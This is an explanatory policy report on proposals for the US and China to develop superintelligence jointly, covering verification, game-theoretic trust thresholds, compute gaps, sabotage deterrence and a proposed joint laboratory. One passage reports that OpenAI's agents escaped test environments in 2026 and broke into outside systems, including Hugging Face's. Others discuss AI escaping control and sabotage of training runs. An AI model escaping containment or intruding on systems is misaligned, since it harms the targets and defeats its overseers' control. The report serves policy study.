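# Shared US–China Development of Superintelligence: Chinese Participation, Verification and the Risk of Cheating

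## The proposal, the argument and the terms

Shared development is a proposed US strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The United States and China would build the most capable AI jointly, or in separate laboratories under common limits, and both would have access to it. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and much of the literature deals instead with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, and assumes that superintelligence may follow soon after. The US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue of 2026 has given the idea a diplomatic setting, but the dispute over it is about two old arms control questions, whether a rival will sign an agreement and whether it will then cheat by secretly breaking it.

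Developers make a modern AI system in a training run. They pass enormous amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months, while software adjusts the system's internal numbers until its output improves. Compute is the computing work or capacity used to train and run AI, measured in operations or chips. It interests diplomats because outsiders have some hope of seeing chips, data centres and power lines, but not algorithms. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It is a matter of degree, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying.

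### Four strategies

The United States could seek a monopoly by reaching superintelligence first and setting the terms for everyone else, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged in 2024. It could deter rivals through what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It could halt development through a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China restricts the scale of training, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It could also develop superintelligence together with China.

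Forms of shared development differ in how closely they bind the two countries. The closest is a single joint laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces this idea to the early American plans for international control of atomic energy. In a looser form, each country keeps its own laboratories, staff and chips but accepts a common ceiling on training runs and common safety rules. The loosest form overlaps with deterrence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a path on which the two countries raise their capabilities slowly and together while each can still threaten sabotage.

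How closely the parties work together affects what they have to check. Partners in a single laboratory see each other's work every day, so they mainly need to worry about what happens elsewhere. If they keep separate laboratories, they also have to worry about what happens at the declared sites.

### The argument in steps

1. A regime that limits superintelligence binds only if it covers every state able to build it.
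2. China is such a state.
3. China must therefore consent, and its consent has a price.
4. Each party must be able to check that the other complies.
5. A closed state, where press, courts, legislature and companies expose little of what government does, can hide more than an open one.
6. A weakly checked deal therefore binds the open party harder.

Steps 1 to 3 support a deal with Beijing, while steps 5 and 6 are reasons against one, so two people can accept every step and still disagree about what Washington should do.

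The case for step 1 is that a superintelligence out of control would harm everyone, whoever built it. A state that holds back gains little safety if another presses on. Rendall and colleagues add the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors judge the same risk separately and the least cautious one decides for all. They also concede that better algorithms will probably let developers reach superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. "Every state able to build it" would then mean more than two states, and a bargain between Washington and Beijing would have to bring in or suppress everyone else.

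Step 2 concerns ability, but much of the dispute is about intent. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that US-associated actors constructed almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, by contrast, has pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a road map to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

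Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, want to limit China's ability to develop advanced AI. Advanced chips, the tools to make them and much of the talent are in Western and allied hands, and they want Washington to deny these to China as broadly as possible. They cite estimates that such chokepoints last five to ten years. If denial worked well enough, the United States would not need China's consent. But they also describe how badly present controls leak, with suspected server smuggling through Singapore and Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Although they count these leaks as evidence against arms control, the leaks are at least as much of a problem for denial.

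Most supporters of a treaty readily grant step 3; Scher and colleagues write that any deal must accommodate the strategic interests of both powers. Aschenbrenner hoped to avoid most of the concessions by winning first and then negotiating from strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that this would work only if China did nothing while the United States pulled ahead, and then either gave in to intimidation or could be defeated with acceptable losses.

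Sources disagree on step 4. The Oxford report finds that, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. This is a good point about the use of a finished model, but they extend their conclusion to chips and electricity with much less argument. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue more carefully that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

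Dodge and Hochberg also argue most bluntly for steps 5 and 6, basing them as much on law as on secrecy. They argue that American institutions enforce treaties at home, so American companies will more or less obey them, while the Chinese Communist Party will make sure that Chinese companies do not. Their evidence that Beijing intends to cheat on AI is indirect, drawn from its record on trade agreements and from how Weimar Germany, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union behaved under earlier treaties.

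### How much trust a deal needs

How good verification has to be depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, expresses this in numbers. It assigns a value to each outcome of a deal from one state's point of view.

| | The other state complies | The other state breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| This state complies | R = 10 | S = 0 |
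| This state breaks the deal | T = 6 | P = 2 |

R is the value of mutual compliance, T of cheating alone, P of a race between both, and S of complying while the other cheats. Let q be the chance, in this state's estimate, that the other complies. Complying is then worth qR + (1 − q)S on average, and breaking the deal qT + (1 − q)P. When R exceeds T and P exceeds S, the state does at least as well by complying if

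q ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the values in the table, this comes to 2 / (4 + 2), or one third. A state that thought the other was twice as likely to cheat as to comply would still expect to lose nothing by complying. Game theorists call this kind of game a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states comply and one where both race, and both states prefer the first.

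If T rises from 6 to 12, cheating yields 12 rather than 10 when the other side complies, and 2 rather than 0 when it does not. No degree of trust is enough, because cheating yields more even if the other side is certain to comply. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would be better off complying. A deal can then survive only if something from outside, such as a good chance of detection and punishment, brings T back below R.

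The fear of being the only one to keep the deal, by contrast, raises the trust required without changing the type of game. If T stays at 6 and S falls from 0 to −10, the game remains a trust dilemma, but the threshold rises from one third to three quarters. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, answers a common argument for racing by pointing out that the prospect of losing, however terrible, never turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma on its own.

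### Which game the race resembles

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume a trust dilemma. They grant the two premises used by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. They argue that these premises make racing ruinous, even for the leading state.

Their first reason is the risk of war. A superintelligence that could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent would give that rival grounds to attack data centres and chip plants before the project was finished. The project would be too big to hide, and its lead would vanish if spies could steal the work. Their second reason is loss of control. To overwhelm every other military and every other AI, a system would need a very sudden jump in capability, which would leave the least time to work out how to control it. Third, even a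 controlled system would give the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it the same crushing advantage over fellow citizens, which is hard to reconcile with a race run in the name of liberal democracy.

So winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint (R exceeds T). Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for R, 2 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S. (Their printed table has T and S the wrong way round for the game they describe.) These values give a threshold of one ninth in the formula above, which fits their conclusion that verification could be far from perfect and still support a deal.

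Another example in the same paper is much less favorable to cooperation. Washington is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers no better than losing control. Building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and abstaining a 20% risk, so a state that puts survival first will build. Washington would abstain only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. This is also a trust dilemma, so the term covers both cases where a state needs 11% confidence in the other side's restraint and cases where it needs 90%. A monitoring scheme that easily met the lower threshold would be useless if it couldn't meet the higher one when that was required.

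*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) is less pessimistic than its title, because it finds that the race can also be a coordination game. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents catastrophes such as uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction or a great-power war. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a coordination game if the loss is larger.

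In RAND's model, the trust a state needs in its rival equals the gain from haste divided by the shared cost c, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24. The state then needs 10% confidence in its rival if c is 240, and 80% if c is 30. If c is below 24, even certainty is not enough, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The model therefore covers both games, and a government's belief about c mostly determines which one it thinks it is playing and how much trust it needs. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate c. They find that two governments will accelerate if both rate the first-mover advantage above the risk, and that two that both rate the risk higher can cooperate if they have robust ways to share information and verify.

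They also model the game over many rounds. In each round, AGI may or may not arrive, and both countries benefit from ordinary progress. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI looks distant and steady work brings greater benefits than haste in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, those interim benefits count for less. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's objection that arms control would be least stable on the threshold of superintelligence, when breakout (openly leaving the deal and racing ahead with what one already holds) is too easy and too tempting.

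Later models mostly confirm that the outcome depends heavily on perceived danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage, and finds conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that grow over time. According to the forum post, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%.

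Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that the two states are equals. Besides mutual restraint, mutual racing and the trust dilemma, they find a fourth possibility, in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. They think there is currently limited room for a moratorium. Dodge and Hochberg describe a similar case when they write that China, being behind, gains from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up.

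Whether American openness is a handicap also depends on whether the situation is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, Beijing complies once it is confident enough that Washington is complying, and America's free press, courts and talkative employees provide much of that confidence. Washington has less confidence in Beijing's compliance because it can see less of what China is doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, Beijing would cheat even if it were sure that Washington was complying, and openness would only assure it that the United States was holding back. Neither Katzke and Futerman's model nor the RAND study's accounts for one state being able to hide more than the other.

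## A coalition of democracies that leaves China out

Aschenbrenner's 2024 plan is the best-known alternative to a deal with Beijing. The United States and its democratic allies would get far enough ahead to be sure of reaching superintelligence first, and would offer China terms only once China could see that it had lost. If that can work, Washington does not need to make concessions beforehand to get China's consent.

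### Win first, negotiate afterwards

Aschenbrenner's plan starts with security. He thought Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms, or even the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), from American laboratories almost at will, so any lead would be worthless until the laboratories were secure. The laboratories would then work with the intelligence agencies and the armed forces in an American-led project, and build their largest computing clusters at home rather than in dictatorships that offered easy money. With the support of allied democracies, the project would aim for a lead of about two years. It could use part of that lead at the most dangerous moment, for instance by pausing for six months to make sure it could control its systems. Once China knew it would lose the race, the United States would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful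 benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and non-proliferation.

Aschenbrenner expected AI to compress a century of military research into less than a decade, so that even a two-year lead would be a large military advantage. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in a hundred hours. He thought such an advantage might even let the leading side find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons.

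In the same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the goods they need a "DX Rating", its highest priority, which puts an order ahead of a supplier's other business. The recommendation includes no role for allies and no offer to China at the end.

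Private companies have done most of the building since then. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that the biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2% of US GDP. They want democracies to pool their sites, power, capital and supply chains because they think no country, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. By their figures, the allies would add little computing power at present. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic cluster in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

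The same paper models where data centres are most profitable and finds that speed matters most. A year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest because large projects move fastest there. The Emirates are a monarchy, so a coalition that admitted only democracies would exclude one of the two best places to build.

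Aschenbrenner's two-year lead has not materialised either. The writer Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that American frontier laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones.

### China's position in late 2026

The gap between the United States and China is much wider in computing power than in models. Wang puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine times.

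Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, illustrates the difference. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from the outside. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They concluded that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910B chips were in operation, equivalent in computing power to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

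The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times as much capacity as Horinger. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only an eighth as much as Colossus 2. It is not about to catch up, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028.

Comparing two sites could mislead if China spread its chips across more sites, but Huawei's sales suggest a real shortage. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each is equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, so together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or roughly three fifths of Colossus 2. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, and they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

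China's production of AI chips is limited partly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

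Aschenbrenner expected electricity, rather than chips, to limit the largest clusters, and he thought this would favour China because it builds power plants quickly. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, still see China's power build-out as a way to narrow the gap with the US. But more power can't narrow the gap much while Huawei has so few chips to use it.

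Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity and not far below that of Colossus 2. Rented machines help Chinese developers in ordinary times, but Beijing could hardly rely on them in an open race against the United States, because they are in other countries and their owners can cut off the service.

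### What the lead can buy

Parrack makes the best recent case for acting without China's consent, although he is arguing for slowing down. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and several technology leaders called for "pacing" the frontier. Parrack takes this to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while companies continue putting AI to use. He argues that the United States can do this on its own because it is several years ahead in compute, though only a few months ahead in research.

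A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, roughly the square root of 3.5, because researchers can't split all their work into parallel tasks. Suppose the United States stopped for six months and China gained six months on it. If American laboratories then resumed at 1.9 times China's speed, they would gain 0.9 months on China each month and recover the lost ground in just under seven months.

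Compute also determines how many AI workers a country can run. If China had one unit of compute and the United States nine, and each spent half a unit on research, China would have 0.5 units left for everything else and the United States 8.5, or 17 times as much. If four rival American laboratories duplicated each other's work, each spending half a unit, the United States would have 7 units left, or 14 times as much as China.

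The coalition strategy depends on keeping American advances from reaching China. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal weights, copy algorithmic secrets or train its own models on the outputs of American ones, and says the laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a state. There is some reason to think knowledge already leaks quickly, by legal or illegal means. If American laboratories really did research almost twice as fast and kept the results to themselves, their lead should be growing well beyond six to nine months.

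Even if the coalition had a secure lead, China would still be outside its rules. An American pause would not limit what Huawei and its customers do at Horinger. Excluding China gives the coalition time to work out how to control superintelligence, and it works if the coalition succeeds before China builds its own. Aschenbrenner would answer that the coalition's final offer brings China in. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb.

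That precedent fits small powers much better than China. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. China tested its own in 1964, after a national effort called Project 596, which the USCC chapter describes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left both countries with their arsenals. An American lead in nuclear weapons had not stopped either country from building its own, and neither agreed to disarm in exchange for reactors.

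### Restraint through sabotage

China might also refuse to wait for the final offer. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine the Commission's project as a compound in the American desert, easy to see by satellite and open to attack. Many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Beijing would have to submit to whoever controlled the finished system, risk that nobody controlled it, or stop the project. They note that Washington seriously considered a similar attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme.

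Hendrycks and his co-authors want this danger to encourage restraint, in a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The threatened attacks would escalate in stages. Spies would first read a laboratory's messages and learn what to target. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt the training data or degrade a training run, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, a state could launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI.

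Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that protecting a data centre by putting it underground would make construction take three to five times as long, and that total costs would run to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could still attack it during construction. They conclude that the standoff already exists and that governments should preserve it by placing data centres far from cities and reaching an understanding not to fortify them, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

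Such a standoff can begin without a treaty, but it becomes safer as the two sides cooperate. A state that can threaten sabotage can also demand inspections, and the threatened state has reason to allow them because they show that an ordinary commercial data centre is harmless. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Their proposal therefore postpones an agreement with China and is meant to improve the terms for reaching one.

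Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan, because it requires China to be able to penetrate the laboratories that he needs to keep secure. IAPS therefore concludes that people who prefer the standoff to an American race should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity.

### Why the threat may fail

RAND's researchers made the main early criticisms in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), where they feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". As Michael Mazarr later summarised the criticisms in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Data centres abroad would add to the targets, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts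 that data centres will draw more attention from adversaries who want to hurt a rival. No obvious threshold separates a dangerous project from a merely impressive one, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack.

The objection that there are hundreds of targets is strong against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but weaker against hacking to spoil one very large training run. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. The objection that there is no clear threshold is harder to answer, because it applies to every kind of sabotage.

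Mazarr also thinks that sabotage deterrence reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas sabotage deterrence makes first strikes routine.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that it is hard to know when to strike. Spies who count chips and data centres can miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less hardware than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts that end before spies report them, and it may be spread across many laboratories. Spying to measure a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its work. A government could miss a new design altogether, or it could see China buying chips for a national cloud service, take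 this as the start of a race, and attack without cause.

The same article says that Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because China has fewer restrictions on domestic counterintelligence and its leading companies have close ties to the state. American openness makes Beijing less likely to mistake an ordinary American project for a secret one, but it also gives Beijing more chances to sabotage a real American bid for dominance, while Washington might not detect a Chinese one. Deterrence by sabotage therefore restrains the open state more, as a badly verified treaty would.

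### How likely the standoff is

IAPS breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a rough probability. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%). The second is that, given the first, China carries out attacks that set American AI back by at least six months (60%). The third is that, given the first two, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold.

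These are one researcher's judgements, but they show where the argument is vulnerable. The first claim could fail if China trusts its nuclear weapons to survive even a superintelligent attack. The second could fail if China expects to copy American models soon after they appear, or fears retaliation. The third is more plausible if China offers to limit its own development in return, because backing down would then be part of a bargain.

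For those who believe in the standoff, the safest of the likely paths is the slow joint advance that IAPS describes, which is very close to shared development. It also needs many of the same mechanisms, because each side will be tempted to break out in secret unless it can verify what the other is doing. Sabotage could bring China into negotiations without American concessions, but the two governments would still have to agree on what to limit and how to check it.

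Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, would require less of China. The two governments would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its infrastructure and society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, rely on resilience too in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), which proposes neither winning the race nor restricting its pace.

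Mazarr's case depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no country will gain absolute dominance at a single moment. If he is right, much of the reason for preventive war disappears. But if a fully automated research programme could produce a sudden jump, dispersed data centres and better-defended power grids would do little against a system that had escaped its makers' control. Neither RAND strategy limits the development of such a system, so only someone who thinks limits are unnecessary could accept these strategies as a substitute for a deal with China.

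### A partnership of middle powers

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published at Oxford, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that "bridge powers" build frontier models together instead of choosing between an American project and a Chinese one. These are countries with significant AI talent and infrastructure, but too little of either to compete alone. Abecassis and colleagues fear that without such a partnership, these countries will either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners could withdraw service or copy sensitive data, or avoid those systems and fall behind. The partnership would have a few core sites, and members would contribute money, chips, data or staff in return for rights to the models, roughly as European states share the costs of the physics laboratory CERN.

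A group of rich countries could afford the training runs and clusters. The blueprint projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. Computing power is a bigger problem. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If all of these were Nvidia B200s or B300s, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the five sites together would have the equivalent of about 1.25 million H100s, only slightly more than Colossus 2 already has. The partnership would also depend on American companies for most of its chips.

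The coalition's claim to talent is weaker than it looks. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That total includes people who left for American companies long ago and would have to be persuaded to return.

The partnership could give its members secure access to AI and more weight in negotiations over global rules. It would not restrain the United States or China, and if it succeeded, any global limit would need the consent of one more frontier AI developer.

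### Rules that need China and rules that do not

Allies can agree among themselves on how to protect model weights, what tests a system must pass before release and how to report accidents. These rules help even if China ignores them, because a badly secured or badly tested American system is itself a danger to Americans. Allies can also follow Parrack's pacing for as long as the lead lasts.

A ceiling on all frontier development is different because it is supposed to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before they can control it. If it bound only the allies, it would eventually leave the first attempt to China. China's shortage of chips, which American export controls help to maintain, determines how long that would take, but the coalition would still need China's agreement or some means of forcing it to comply.

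Limits on publishing model weights would work only partly without China. Suppose the allies forbid their companies to release the weights of any model that could help a terrorist design a pathogen. As AI Frontiers notes, leading Chinese firms increasingly publish their models' weights. If those firms are six to nine months behind and keep publishing, the ban delays the terrorist by roughly that long. A longer delay requires China to adopt the rule too.

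## A joint US–China laboratory

The most direct way to include China is to build the most advanced AI systems with it. Goldstein and Salib (2025) proposed this in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, published on Lawfare, an American website about national security law. They would merge a leading developer from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a single laboratory that might be called OpenSeek.

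### Why a promise to share is not enough

Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament for AI. A government that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but one that gives up frontier AI also gives up the cures, inventions and income that the same models would bring. The leader could instead share its models, since a model is a file that can be copied almost for free. If the leader always handed over its best model, the laggard would catch up at once and neither side would gain much by racing.

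But neither government could believe the other's promise to do this. Washington could send Beijing its second-best model and keep the best one in a secret laboratory, and Beijing could do the same. The recipient could test the model it received but couldn't compare it with a model it didn't know existed.

With OpenSeek, neither government would have to rely on such a promise. Both would put their AI investment into the laboratory, which would offer the highest pay and the world's largest stock of chips to attract the best researchers from both countries. It would train one base model and then fine-tune it (train it further on selected material) into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. Each country would get roughly half of the inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models). Otherwise one country might have the best model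 in the world but be able to run very few copies of it.

### Staying ahead of everyone else

The plan works only while OpenSeek leads the world, and it could lose that lead without anyone cheating. A merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave out Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and many others. If Google pulled ahead, the United States would have a better model than China, and OpenSeek would no longer reassure Beijing. Government money might not prevent this, because private companies are paying for most of the American build-out. Washington would probably have to absorb OpenSeek's American competitors or limit what they train, and Beijing would have to do the same with its own. But if both governments can enforce such limits, they could also jointly regulate separate laboratories instead of merging them.

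A secret national laboratory is a harder problem, and the merger would give it a better starting point. The laboratory could use everything OpenSeek discovers and add its own work, so it would never be far behind, and any discovery it kept to itself could put it ahead.

By Parrack's rule of thumb, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a hidden laboratory with a tenth of OpenSeek's compute would work about 32% as fast as OpenSeek. If it received all of OpenSeek's results and never duplicated them, it would be almost four months ahead after a year. In practice its lead would be smaller, because both laboratories would be working on the same problems from the same starting point and would duplicate a lot of work. Still, four months is more than half of the low estimate of America's present lead over China. The actual advantage would depend on how much compute a state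 could hide.

Goldstein and Salib could reply that a secret laboratory needs excellent researchers, and that the best ones would be at OpenSeek, where foreign colleagues would notice if they stopped turning up. People who work together every day also learn roughly what the other side knows. This is a real advantage of one laboratory over two, but it offers less protection against a researcher who stays at OpenSeek and takes a good idea to the home government before telling colleagues. China could order its researchers to do this with less fear of exposure than the United States would have, because a Chinese researcher who objected would have no free press or independent court to turn to.

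### Who holds the weights

Goldstein and Salib do not say who would hold the model's weights. If each government took a copy, neither could cut the other off, but both could build on their copies in secret, and nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. If the weights stayed in the laboratory and both governments used the model over a network, building on it in secret would be harder, but the country that hosted the servers could cut off the other. The separate national versions and the split of inference compute fit better with each government having its own copy.

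Either country's armed forces could then use the model. Goldstein and Salib seem to accept this, since they expect the balance of power to survive if both superpowers have powerful AI. Many in Washington would object that the United States was arming China. According to a document from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, Beijing's stated position for decades has been to use any technology China acquires for military purposes.

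The equal split of computing power would also be a very large American concession. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China overall. If the same ratio holds for inference compute, the United States would go from 90% of the combined total to 50%, and China from 10% to 50%.

### The legal obstacles

The US government would have to change several laws and regulations or grant sweeping exceptions. The export controls that limit chip sales to China also contain a "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen on a work visa in the US as an export to China. OpenSeek's American staff might therefore need licences to discuss some of their work with Chinese colleagues in the same office. Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, including through joint ventures,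 and the president can block a Chinese purchase of an American developer on national security grounds. The finished model could also face restrictions. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that Washington now has a de facto licensing regime for American AI models.

Neither government shows much sign of wanting to remove these obstacles. Even for the modest talks of 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised the two governments not to discuss export controls or access to American models. OpenAI told reporters in May 2026 that it would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*, but such a body would fall far short of a merger. Beijing closely guards DeepSeek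 as a matter of national security, according to Futurism's *Controlled Opposition*.

### The example of ITER

The United States and China are already partners in ITER, a very large research project that is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The other members are the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia. The reactor is meant to produce 500 megawatts of power by fusing hydrogen nuclei, using 50 megawatts of heating, though it will not generate electricity.

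The seven members work under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). Each sends up to four representatives to a council, which must be unanimous to appoint the director-general, set the total budget, change the cost shares or admit a new member. It tries to decide most other matters by consensus and, if that fails, holds a vote weighted by contributions. The European Union pays 45.6% of the costs and the other six members pay 9.1% each, according to Asia Times. The United States and China therefore contribute equally, and the five other members can settle many of their disagreements. OpenSeek would have only two members, so any serious disagreement could end in deadlock.

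Members contribute mostly by building parts of the reactor and sending them to France. In June 2025, for example, ITER (2025) reported that a Chinese-led consortium had installed a section of the reactor vessel and that the United States had finished a module of the central magnet. Each member can make its most sensitive parts at home, and the agreement leaves national export controls in force. Congress also set conditions on American membership, including full access to ITER's data, a fair share of high-technology manufacturing and no liability for cost overruns on other members' components (Congressional Research Service, *ITER*, 2025).

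The members of an AI laboratory could contribute chips, electricity and staff, much as members of the ITER fusion project contribute parts for its reactor. An ITER member that builds a magnet at home does not have a reactor, but AI training combines everything into one set of weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the whole product.

ITER's rules on intellectual property are generous. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) explains that they distinguish what a member already had from what it invents while working on ITER. Members own both, but they must license their ITER inventions to the other members, free of charge and irrevocably, for publicly funded fusion research. Any member except the European host may leave once the agreement has been in force for ten years, and the licences remain in force after it leaves. For a laboratory building superintelligence,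 such terms would make breakout easier, since a state could acquire all the laboratory's knowledge, leave and carry on alone.

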